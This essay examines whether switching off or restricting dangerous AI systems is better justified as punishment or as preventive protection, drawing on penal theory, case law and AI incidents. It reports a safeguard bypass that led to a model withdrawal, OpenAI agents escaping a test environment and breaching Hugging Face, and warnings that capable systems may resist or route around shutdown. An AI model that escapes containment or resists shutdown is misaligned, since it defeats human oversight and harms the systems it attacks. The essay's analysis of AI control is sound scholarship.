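# Incapacitation as a justification for switching off or restricting dangerous AI systems

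## What incapacitation means, for people and for AI systems

Incapacitation prevents harm by taking away the power to cause it. For example, imprisoning a burglar keeps him from breaking into houses, and suspending an AI model keeps it from answering anyone. The idea comes from the theory of punishment, where it is a standard justification for prison, and it appears to apply to machines too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the episode shows lawmakers now have to work out how to stop AI systems already in use, as well as how to regulate them before release.

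Penal theorists usually list four aims of punishment. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, whether or not any further good comes of it. Deterrence works by threat. Punishing a burglar may frighten off others (general deterrence) or persuade that burglar not to risk it again (specific deterrence). Rehabilitation changes the offender's motives or skills so that he no longer chooses crime. Incapacitation removes his opportunity to commit crime and leaves his wishes as they are. Abbott and Sarch (2019) point out in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that US federal sentencing law has room for all four. A single prison term may serve several of them at once.

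Deterrence and incapacitation can require different sentence lengths. A deterrent sentence has to be harsh enough to outweigh the temptation to offend, and harsher for worse crimes, so that someone set on offending has a reason to choose the lesser crime. An incapacitative sentence should last as long as the offender poses a genuine threat, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*. That could mean a short sentence for a terrible crime if the offender is now harmless, or a very long one for a modest crime if the offender is still dangerous.

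Incapacitation is also the only one of the four that does not depend on the target's mind. Retribution requires someone who can be guilty, and reform requires someone with motives that can be changed. Threats do not deter people who do not understand them or cannot control what they do, a point that Pomona College course notes draw from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deterrence and reform are meant to influence an offender's choices, while incapacitation restricts them.

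This matters for AI because people disagree about whether AI systems have minds. Abbott and Sarch thought in 2019 that AI systems would probably not respond to punishment, though they allowed that someone could in theory build one that did. The case for suspending a system doesn't depend on whether it has a mind or responds to punishment. If a model has been giving strangers usable instructions for making a pathogen, taking the service down stops it. However, Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system can act strategically against an attempt to stop it, by resisting or routing around the interruption, so a mind may make a system harder to incapacitate.

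### A sentence and a preventive measure

States restrain plenty of people who have committed no crime, and the usual tool for telling that apart from punishment is a definition of Hart's. In Abbott and Sarch's restatement it has five elements:

1. The treatment involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that person's offence.
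4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
5. The authority behind it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

Suppose a hospital detains a man because doctors think his mental illness makes him a danger to others. The detention is unpleasant, and officials impose it on purpose, so the first and fourth elements hold. But he has committed no offence, and nobody thinks he has, so the second and third elements fail. The fifth fails too, because there is no breach for the authority to respond to. Abbott and Sarch therefore do not count this kind of detention as punishment, nor the seizure of assets before a conviction. They leave arrest as an open case, because it follows a suspected offence but precedes any finding of guilt.

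Brown Coverdale and Wringe, in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, call Hart's definition widely accepted but note that some philosophers find it inadequate or think censure is also essential to punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) defines punishment as both intentionally burdensome and condemnatory, whereas a parking ticket may burden a driver without condemning anyone. Adding censure to the definition only widens the gap between punishment and quarantine, because a state that quarantines the carrier of an infectious disease does not blame her for it.

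The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments that incapacitation is not a genuinely punitive aim, and an imagined case shows why someone might think so. If a state could remove a burglar's ability to burgle without his noticing any loss, it would incapacitate him completely. This would deter no one, since there would be nothing to fear, and a retributivist would object that the burglar had gone unpunished. When a state imprisons someone to incapacitate him, the hardship he suffers is a side effect.

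The two kinds of restraint therefore need different justifications, even when both put a person in the same cell. A sentence responds to a proven act, and on most views it may not exceed what the offender deserves. Abbott and Sarch give the example of executing a jaywalker, which would be wrong even if it saved lives by deterring others. A preventive measure rests on expected harm and needs no conviction. Since it does not depend on what the person deserves, any limit on it has to come from elsewhere. The legal philosopher Alec Walen tries to supply such limits in a 2026 book. According to Rutgers Law's *New Book*, the announcement from his university, he allows four grounds for restricting a person's liberty: deserved punishment, forfeited rights, an enforceable duty to restrain oneself, and a lack of accountability. Each ground has its own limits, and he objects to practices that blur them.

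The June 2026 withdrawal was a preventive measure by Hart's test. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. It alleged no offence by Anthropic or the models, and no court convicted anyone. Some writers want AI systems to be prosecuted, including the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that a machine can be criminally liable. But a government does not have to settle that dispute before acting to take a model out of service.

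### What there is to switch off

A burglar has one body, and the prison either holds it or doesn't. "The model" is a looser target.

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The organisation that trains the model is its developer. The weights produce answers only when someone loads them onto chips and runs them, and each running copy is called an instance. A popular model may have thousands of instances running at once, all from the same weights. The public uses a deployed service, which consists of the instances, the user accounts, the interface, and the filters on what goes in and comes out. The service offers separate functions, such as searching the web, running code, or letting a customer train the model further for a special purpose. The operator can turn off one of these functions and leave the others running.

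Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that the same model weights can support services with quite different dangers. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with classifiers, programs that sort incoming requests, which diverted anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It offered Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The withdrawal in June closed both services but left the weights intact, so the services could later be restored.

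The effect of a shutdown order depends on what it targets. Ending an instance stops one conversation or task, but users can start others. Closing the public service still leaves the developer able to run the model in-house. Deleting the weights removes the model only if nobody else has a copy. Somebody else nearly always has a copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, excludes open-weight models because its proposed restrictions would be largely unenforceable for them.

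Even without a leaked or published copy, stopping an activity in one place may not stop the system behind it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it out without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to work out that the agents were its own. Hugging Face had protected its own machines, but it could not switch off the agents because it did not know whose they were.

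### From slowing a service to deleting a model

There are many options between leaving a system alone and destroying it. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and permitted uses, and a final group, shutdown, which ranges from withdrawal to destruction. The table below lists the main options roughly in order of severity.

| Measure | What keeps running | Can the operator undo it? |
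|---|---|---|
| Slow the service, for example by capping prompts per hour | Everything, at lower volume | Yes, by lifting the cap |
| Disable a function, such as web browsing, or filter out a subject | The rest of the service | Yes, though a change to the weights needs a saved earlier version |
| Limit the users, by blocking some or admitting only those on a list | The service, for those who remain | Yes, by reopening access |
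| Suspend the service, or cut power to the machines that host it | Nothing on those machines; the weights stay in storage | Yes, by restarting it |
| Delete the weights | Nothing, unless a copy survives elsewhere | No |

Operators can combine these measures. In one imagined case from O'Brien and colleagues, journalists discover that agents built on a company's model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company reinstates a cap on prompts per hour for everyone except customers on a safety-critical list, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap after spending several months identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. The company never has to take the model offline. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, lists a similar range of options for platform operators: slowing access, suspending a particular customer, rolling back to an earlier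 version, retiring a version with notice to those who depend on it, and, in a catastrophe, terminating the platform. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, has a shorter list. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

A restriction can also be undone against the wishes of the people in charge. O'Brien and colleagues observe that one common training method, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without really removing the dangerous capability. The capability stays in the model's weights, where a clever enough prompt may still reach it. The June directive arose from a similar worry about a known bypass of the safeguards meant to keep the public from using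 Fable's more dangerous abilities.

A different weakness of suspension is that, although it is reversible in principle, somebody has to decide when to reverse it and on what evidence. Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages, finishing with the worldwide release of Fable 5 on 1 July, after it had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez thinks current stopping rules almost entirely neglect the question of when to resume. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. A suspension with no process for ending it may be hard to tell from a retirement. O'Brien and colleagues include among their remedies a moratorium that ends when an independent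 reviewer approves the model's return.

Only deletion rules all this out. A developer could train a replacement on the same data, at great expense, but it would be a new model with new weights, and investigators would lose whatever they might have learned from the old one.

### Four questions for any justification

A criminal sentence requires proof of a defined offence and cannot be more severe than the offender deserves. A preventive measure against an AI system starts with none of these limits, so its defenders have to establish four other things.

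One factor is how dangerous the system is, meaning how likely serious harm is and how grave it would be. Some danger is not enough to justify switching it off, because almost every useful activity carries some risk of harm.

Unlike a conviction, which rests on evidence of something that happened, a preventive measure rests on a forecast. Some forecasts will be false positives, where a system looks dangerous but would have caused no serious harm. Once suspended, such a system has no chance to show that it was harmless. Outsiders had little evidence to judge by in June, when the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm.

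A third question is whether removal is necessary and whether it works. If a cap or a filter would be enough, suspension is excessive, just as a prison term is when it is longer than its aim requires. Removal can also fail to prevent harm even when the person or system remains confined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that imprisoning drug dealers does not appear to reduce drug crime, because someone else quickly takes the dealer's place. Anthropic made much the same point about its own models when it said that other public models had comparable capability.

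The last difference is who bears the burden of restraint. A prisoner bears much of it himself, though his family and taxpayers bear some too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2012 estimate that prisons in 40 US states cost taxpayers $39 billion. With an AI system, the burden may fall almost entirely on other people. When Fable and Mythos became unavailable, it fell on Anthropic and every customer who relied on them, including the cyber-defenders for whom Mythos was meant.

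## The case for switching off an AI system as a punishment

One way to limit when an AI system can be switched off is to treat shutdown as a criminal sentence. A court would try the system for a defined offence and order people to stop using it only if it was found guilty. Hallevy (2015), the idea's best-known defender, writes in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* that perhaps nobody should hold machines criminally liable, "at least yet". He calls such liability an "odd consequence" but thinks it is inevitable unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law.

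### How a machine could be guilty

Hallevy starts from the premise that an offender doesn't need every human ability. A court only has to find that the defendant met the elements of an offence, which for most serious crimes are a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind.

The act requirement is the easier of the two to meet. Giannini writes in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that Hallevy drops the traditional requirement of a willed bodily movement and counts any physical performance as an act, so even a very simple machine can commit one. Giannini notes that this is far from the dominant theory in Western criminal law.

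The state of mind is harder to establish, and Hallevy splits it into awareness and will. In his sense, a system is aware if it takes in facts through its sensors and combines them into a general picture that it can use. His example is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks who is there, and checks the answer against its memory, much as a human guard would. For will, Hallevy borrows a presumption that courts already apply to people, that someone who acts knowingly and foresees a result as highly probable intended that result. A system that calculates that its action will very probably kill someone, and acts anyway, meets the same test. Hallevy accepts that a chess program also meets it when it plays a move that it calculates will probably win, though winning at chess is not an offence.

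The AI system would be the defendant only in some cases. Hallevy (2010) proposed three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. If a person uses a system as a tool for a crime, the person is guilty and the system is an innocent agent. If a programmer plans one crime and the system commits a different or worse one, the programmer may be guilty of that second crime as well. The system itself is the offender only under the direct liability model, where it commits the offence on the basis of its own experience or calculations.

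A theory of punishment can justify switching off an AI system that commits crimes, but it has no obvious way to justify switching off one that is merely useful to criminals, so it leaves out much of what makes AI systems dangerous. In Hallevy's terms, anyone who used the bypass that led to the June withdrawal to commit a crime would be the offender, and Fable would be the innocent agent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are better candidates for direct liability.

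### Sentences for machines

Hallevy's book adapts the death penalty, imprisonment, suspended sentences, probation, public service and fines to machines. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) report in *Till I can get my satisfaction* that such proposals replace execution with deletion. Giannini describes a similar list by the legal scholar Ying Hu, in which destroying a robot is its death sentence, rewriting its moral algorithms is a hospital order, and keeping it out of use is a prison sentence. A robot could also pay a fine out of an insurance fund. For a model in a data centre, Hu's prison sentence is the same as a suspension.

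Unlike the other punishments, community service keeps the offender at work. The speaker in Afflictor's interview *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* prefers it to imprisonment and suggests that an offending robot could help in a library or clean the streets. Community service would be a poor choice for a system that is dangerous whenever it is running.

On Giannini's account, Hallevy thinks two of the four aims of punishment, rehabilitation and incapacitation, carry over to machines. He considers retribution and deterrence useless against a robot, because it does not suffer for what it did or fear what will happen if it does it again, though they may still be worth pursuing against the people involved. Rehabilitation carries over because more training can lead a system to make better decisions, as a court hopes a reformed prisoner will. Incapacitation is a last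 resort, so a court would normally have a system retrained, and would switch it off only if it proved unable to change through learning.

Hu supports robot liability too, but complains that Hallevy never describes in detail which robots he has in mind or explains why society should use criminal law against them. Her own proposal, in *Robot Criminals*, covers only robots that meet three conditions:

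1. The robot can make nontrivial moral decisions, meaning choices between actions that ordinary people might consider right or wrong.
2. It can communicate those decisions to humans, including the alternatives it had and the weight it gave to each.
3. Its operators permit it to act without immediate human supervision.

Many AI agents already meet the third condition. The second is harder to check, because a language model can give reasons on request that have little to do with how it reached its decision.

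Hu's case for prosecuting robots is strongest when no human deserves the blame. After a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the case to illustrate how blame can fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. Hu thinks that convicting the robot would let a community condemn the harm without finding a human culprit, and would give victims some emotional relief. She also expects that employees who had done nothing wrong would be more willing to help investigators, and that manufacturers would add safeguards to keep their robots from being sanctioned.

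### Companies have no bodies either

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) questions what punishment means for an AI agent that has no body. Defenders reply that companies have no bodies either, yet courts regularly convict them. A company that breaks the law can lose its licence, governments can debar it from public contracts, and in extreme cases a court can dissolve it. Each of these penalties removes some or all of the company's power to do harm. The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas argued in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations* (2019) that incapacitation is a workable aim of corporate punishment, even though companies cannot be imprisoned.

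In *United States v. Allegheny Bottling Company* (1988), a federal judge in Virginia thought a company could be imprisoned and considered a prison sentence for a Pepsi bottler. The judge contacted the local US marshal, who said he could carry out the sentence by closing and guarding the plant, or by letting employees come and go while limiting what the company did or sold. These measures are similar to suspending and restricting an AI service.

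In early work, Hallevy claimed there was "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company and convicting an AI system. Hu thinks this claim needs more argument, and she draws on the philosopher Peter French's theory of corporate responsibility to provide it. On that theory, a company acts intentionally when it acts for reasons that come from its own policies and decision procedures. Hu argues that a robot's moral algorithms play the same role.

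*Operational Agency* objects that corporate liability still presupposes a guilty human whose intent the law can attribute to the company, whereas an AI system is legally just property. Hu answers that American courts sometimes hold companies liable when none of their employees are. She may be right about the courts, but her answer doesn't address the fact that a company, unlike an AI system, consists of people who can read a judgment and worry about their jobs. When a government debars a contractor, it incapacitates the company and also frightens its managers. If a court suspends an AI model, it frightens only people at the developer.

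Debarment is also a less helpful example because US procurement rules allow it only to protect the government, expressly not as punishment, and an agency can debar a contractor without a conviction. The corporate analogy is good evidence that the law can restrain an entity that has no body, but weaker evidence that a court has to find that entity guilty first.

### Whether punishment deters machines

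Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) supports Hallevy's doubts about deterrence. Kolt points out that AI agents do not value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term could deter them. He adds that when an AI agent causes harm, the problem is often incompetence. If an AI customer service agent gives wrong information because a question is unfamiliar, threatening it will not improve its answer.

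A developer could in theory build agents that value their freedom, so that the threat of losing it would influence them. Kolt warns that this could backfire, because such agents would have an incentive to resist being shut down. Making AI systems easier to deter could therefore make them harder to incapacitate.

There is also some experimental evidence. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten AI agents, which all ran on the same Grok language model but each had its own written profile. Every game hour, each agent took a turn in which it could talk, work, vote and so on. It could also commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. For intimidation, the sanction was a loss of Influence, a score that affected how much an agent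 earned from work.

The third of their four studies compared two ways of proving a report, with five runs of two game days each. In the first, a report's chance of being proved matched the rate at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over similar crimes, such as 30% for a punch. In the second, the system kept a signed record of every action, so any accurate report succeeded.

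| | Proof at human rates | Proof from a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Reports proven | 21 of 50 | 36 of 39 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

An agent called Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, but it kept committing crimes. Across all agents, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Most of the sanctions that were not followed by another crime came just before the run ended.

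This looks like a clear failure of deterrence, but I would not read too much into it on its own, and its authors don't either.

Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict. The sanctions were also too weak to deter a calculating criminal. By a rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence. With only a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points under the signed record and 34 under proof at human rates, so the gain exceeded the expected penalty in both cases.

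The other nine agents may have been more responsive. They committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, but their instructions also told them so, and that statement alone could explain the drop. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. The evidence so far suggests that a sanction won't stop an agent whose instructions reward it for offending. Whether heavier and more certain penalties would influence other agents is still unknown.

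Removing the opportunity worked much better. In the first two studies, the researchers also ran a version of the town in which the system refused every attempt to commit a crime. Over eight runs it blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor, and no crimes took place. Anchor's wishes hadn't changed, but incapacitation is supposed to work without changing them. The researchers had an interest in this result because they designed the blocking technology, although they registered their plans in advance and published their data. More importantly for Hallevy and Hu, the system stopped Anchor without anyone having to find it guilty first.

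### Whether punishment satisfies people

Punishing a machine might benefit people even if it has no effect on the machine. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents online. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or fully autonomously. Participants wanted to punish the machines, but less than the humans, with average ratings of 1.42 and 2.41 on a four-point scale. They also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machines.

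Participants disagreed that punishment would deter a machine (−0.75) or serve retribution (−0.89), on a different scale where negative scores meant disagreement. They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (+0.55). These answers are close to Hallevy's view of which aims of punishment carry over to machines, except that the survey did not ask about incapacitation. The researchers found the same pattern in a smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since.

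People can want to punish even when they know that punishment is pointless. Ungless and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a computer program cheated people out of a fair share of money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to a harm leaves victims and the public feeling that nobody has dealt with the harm. They have no new data on the size of this gap and call for research to measure it.

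### What a conviction adds to a safety order

In an online forum discussion prompted by the July break-in at Hugging Face, one participant noted that an employee who did the same thing would probably be out of a job and unable to use OpenAI's equipment for further crimes, but saw no comparable change to OpenAI's systems. Another suggested making the model itself criminally liable. Nobody could legally use a convicted model during its sentence, and its creators would have to prove that it was safer before it could return. The ban would also cover existing descendant models unless they were far safer and sufficiently different. The company would still have to pay damages.

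Banning a model and its descendants until certain conditions are met is more practical than sending a robot to prison. Including descendants stops a developer from evading the ban by releasing a lightly modified version under a new name. However, a regulator could impose the same terms through a safety order, without a conviction, and this would limit the models' power to do harm just as much. The ban on descendants already works like a safety order, since a descendant has committed no offence and a court can't punish it for its parent's.

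Defenders of punishing AI systems have to explain what purpose a conviction serves. Hallevy has made this harder by giving up retribution and deterrence, because states also pursue the aims he keeps without convictions, as when a hospital detains a dangerous patient.

Convicting an AI system could publicly condemn what happened as wrong, whereas a safety order only identifies the system as dangerous. Abbott and Sarch, who reject punishing AI, accept that punishment could have this benefit, and the surveys suggest that many people would want it. But switching off a model probably wouldn't express condemnation very well. Hu adopts Hart's definition of punishment and says that a penalty for a robot counts as unpleasant if ordinary members of the community see it that way. Ungless and colleagues cite research in which people did not see being turned off as inherently harmful. If that holds for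 AI models, a suspension may fail Hu's test. Condemning the machine could also help people avoid blame. Air Canada tried to distance itself from wrong information given by its chatbot, and lost the case. Hu insists that a robot's conviction would not absolve anyone else, but a company would have a strong incentive to argue that it did.

Another answer is that a sentence has a fixed term, which would be better than a suspension that drags on because nobody has decided how to end it. But it is hard to decide how long the term should be. Hallevy can't base it on what the system deserves, since he thinks retribution is useless against machines. If it depends on danger, it should end when the danger does, and time alone won't achieve that. People tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, but a model's weights don't change in storage. After three years the system would be as capable of harm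 as on the day of its conviction, unless defences against it had improved. The forum proposal deals with this by also requiring proof of safety, but then the proof protects the public and the fixed term mainly costs the developer money. That may deter companies, since they respond to lost revenue, but a court could get the same effect with a fine.

The best argument for punishment is that a conviction requires a finding of fact. The government gave outsiders little evidence in June, whereas a prosecutor would have had to name an offence, produce evidence for it, and let the other side reply. These protections are valuable to developers and their customers, but they don't depend on guilt. An inquest can establish how someone died without convicting anyone, and a licensing body can hear evidence before it revokes a licence. A criminal trial would add an argument about whether the system intended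 the harm, which matters little to safety. A medical system that kills patients through incompetence needs to be stopped just as urgently as one that meets Hallevy's test for intent.

A court would also have to decide who the defendant is. Ungless and colleagues ask what "the accused" would be when an AI system is distributed or exists in several versions. In the simulated town, all ten agents ran on the same model, but nine of them rarely offended. Convicting the model would shut down the whole town, whereas if the court convicted only Anchor, rewriting its profile could solve most of the problem.

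A finding of fact is also unreliable if the wrong party controls the evidence. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform, kept the only log and judged every report. When the researchers programmed this host to cheat, it upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints about its own agents. When every organisation could check the record, none of the same false reports succeeded. Developers hold most of the records of what their models do, so a court would need an independent way to check those records.

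Finally, a dangerous system can keep causing harm during a long trial. Someone would have to suspend it before the verdict, as courts hold dangerous defendants in custody. The forum proposal allows for this by suggesting the ban might also cover models that have only been charged. At that stage nobody has proved an offence, so the reason for switching the system off has to be the danger it poses.

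## The case for switching off an AI system as protection, without any offence

If danger can justify suspending a system before a verdict, it might also justify suspending one that will never face a trial. People readily accept this reasoning for a car with faulty brakes but are much less willing to accept it for a human being. The case for requiring less justification to suspend a machine depends on the reasons for that reluctance.

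### Why the state can rarely detain people for what they may do

Suppose a reliable forecast shows that, of a hundred men who have never broken the law, sixty will seriously injure someone within a year. Detaining all hundred would protect sixty victims, but most legal systems would not allow it. One reason is that the other forty men are harmless. Another is that the sixty have done nothing yet, and each could still decide not to hurt anyone.

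Walen (2011) argues in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* that, out of respect for its citizens, a state should normally presume that they will obey the law, leave them free, and hold them to account if they offend. Otherwise it treats them as "potentially dangerous animals". Walen does allow that someone who commits a very serious crime, or a string of serious ones, can lose this presumption for a time as part of his punishment. The state may then keep holding him after his ordinary sentence ends.

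Jean Floud and Warren Young defended a similar presumption of harmlessness in a 1981 report for the Howard League, a British penal reform charity. According to *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report* (Bottoms and Brownsword, 1982), the report allowed extra detention only for an offender who threatened grave harm, was at fault, and had caused or risked grave harm before, and only if nothing less restrictive would do. Bottoms and Brownsword objected that these conditions would wrongly rule out quarantine. The carrier of a deadly disease is not at fault, yet few people think the state must let her board a plane. Floud and Young could avoid this result only by confining their principle to sentencing.

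The British legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. But they say it must reconcile this with a duty to treat people as responsible moral agents, and use coercion only as a last resort.

American law mostly follows what the legal scholar Stephen Morse calls "desert/disease jurisprudence", under which the state may confine people because they deserve it, or because they are disordered and cannot be held responsible. A dangerous adult who is sane and has committed no crime fits neither category and stays free. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse thinks these limits protect liberty best, though he admits they make the public somewhat less safe.

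### What American courts have allowed

The leading case on detention without a conviction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, with racketeering that included conspiracy to murder. A judge ordered him held until trial because no bail conditions would keep other people safe. The Court upheld the law behind the order by six votes to three, reasoning that Congress had meant to protect the public rather than to punish, and that the detention wasn't excessive for that purpose.

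The law covered only people arrested for certain serious offences. Prosecutors needed probable cause to believe that the suspect had committed the crime, and then had to prove his dangerousness by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The suspect could have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. If the judge detained him, the judge had to give written reasons, and the suspect could appeal the detention at once. Other legislation limited the wait for trial. The majority called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception" to liberty.

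The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) went further, because no trial was pending. Leroy Hendricks had abused children repeatedly since the 1950s and was about to leave prison after nearly ten years. He told a jury that he could not control the urge when under stress. Kansas had him committed under a new law on sexually violent predators, and the Court upheld the commitment by five votes to four. It held that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment, and that the state must also prove an additional factor, such as a mental abnormality that makes it hard for the person to control his behaviour. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Court explained that the state must prove serious difficulty with self-control, but not a complete lack of it.

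Kansas had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and again every year, and Hendricks was entitled to release as soon as he was safe. The Court allowed his confinement even if he could not be treated. It compared him to someone with an untreatable and highly contagious disease, whom a state could confine without punishing.

In both cases the Court looked for something that weakened the person's claim to be trusted. Salerno faced a serious charge backed by evidence, and Hendricks had trouble controlling himself.

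### Quarantine without blame

The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes the comparison with disease the basis of a whole theory of criminal justice. Gregg Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out Pereboom's argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Criminals don't deserve to suffer for what they did, because nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve it.
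2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not to blame for their condition either.
3. The state may nevertheless quarantine carriers in some cases, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, it may detain a dangerous criminal even if he deserves no blame.

Caruso and Pereboom base the third step on the right of self-defence rather than on a calculation that detention does more good than harm. They think a pure calculation would make it too easy to use one person for the benefit of others. Self-defence permits only the force that the threat requires, so under their theory a mild disease doesn't justify quarantine, and a minor criminal tendency might justify only some monitoring. The state must choose the least restrictive measure that protects the public, and may not make a detained person's life any worse than safety requires.

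Caruso also argues that a state should try to rehabilitate the offenders it detains, just as it should try to cure the patients it quarantines. He adds that the state has a duty to prevent crime. Health systems resort to quarantine when prevention has failed, so a government that relies on detention should also be working on poverty, homelessness and untreated mental illness.

Most objections to this theory are about what it would do to people. The legal scholar Michael Corrado fears that it would draw too many of them into the system, since merely posing a danger could be enough. McCormick, a critic whom Caruso answers, argues that because doctors can diagnose psychopathy at a very young age, a state could lock up psychopaths as soon as the diagnosis suggested a serious threat. She thinks this would go against the spirit of Caruso's own theory. Lavazza, Levin and Farina also object to the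 theory in *The Quarantine Model and its Limits* (2023), arguing that it denies the very idea of criminal justice.

These problems are serious when the theory is applied to people, but few of them arise for AI systems. Quarantining an AI system does not require anyone to reject free will or criminal justice.

### Why a lower danger could be enough for a machine

In Walen's account, the state presumes a citizen harmless and leaves him free because he can govern his own conduct and has a claim to be treated accordingly. If an AI system has no claim to liberty, a regulator does not wrong it by restricting it on a forecast of harm, even a mistaken one. The danger still has to outweigh what people lose when the system stops, but not any loss to the system itself. A danger too small to justify detaining a person could therefore justify suspending an AI system.

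The argument applies even to complex or unpredictable systems. An AI agent may weigh several options and could well choose a harmless one. That possibility makes the forecast less certain, but it does not give the agent a right to have the state wait until it acts.

In discussing self-defence, Ferzan's *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (2014) contrasts two people who endanger you. The first points a gun at you and announces that he will kill you. By choosing to threaten you, he gives up his right to complain if you stop him, even though he might have changed his mind. The second is a man whom your enemy has pushed down a well while you are standing at the bottom. You will die if he lands on you, but you could disintegrate him first with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether you may do so, because he has done nothing to lose his right to life. An AI system may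 be just as blameless, but if it has no right to life, switching it off does not raise the same difficulty.

For the same reason, it matters less whether the threat is imminent. Yaffe (2011) argues in *Prevention and Imminence* that the justification for harming someone to prevent future conduct is often much weaker if the conduct is not imminent. Waiting gives a person time to reconsider. With a machine, the main reason to wait is that its developer might fix it.

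For many products, the law does not presume harmlessness. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas no free country makes adults prove that they are safe before they leave the house. The 2024 chapter *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* takes a similar approach to robots that learn from experience, favouring strict licensing, with compensation for victims, over punishing people merely for developing such robots.

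This argument depends on AI systems having no claim to liberty, which could turn out to be false. The same chapter calls it premature to treat humans and robots as equivalent, and doubts that great cognitive ability alone would lead people to demand rights for robots. But that is a prediction about public opinion, and the public could be wrong. If some systems did have interests of their own, suspending them and keeping their weights would be much easier to defend than deleting them.

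### How British law restrains dangerous dogs

Walen objects to treating people as dangerous animals, but the law also has to deal with actual dangerous animals. A dog moves and reacts on its own, and nobody holds it responsible for what it does. British law has three main ways to restrain one:

| Route | What the court has to find | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Civil complaint under the Dogs Act 1871 | The dog is dangerous and its owner does not keep it under proper control | Control measures or destruction |
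| Prosecution of the owner under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 | The dog was dangerously out of control | Destruction, either at once or only if the owner fails to control the dog in future |
| Ban on certain types of dog under the 1991 Act | The dog belongs to a banned type | Destruction, unless the dog is no danger to the public and the owner obtains an exemption |

Suppose a dog repeatedly lunges at joggers in a park but has never bitten anyone. A neighbour or the police can complain to a magistrates' court under the Dogs Act 1871. Nobody has to prove a crime or an injury. If the court finds that the dog is dangerous and not under proper control, it can order the owner to muzzle it, keep it on a lead, or keep it out of the park. An owner who disobeys commits an offence and can be fined.

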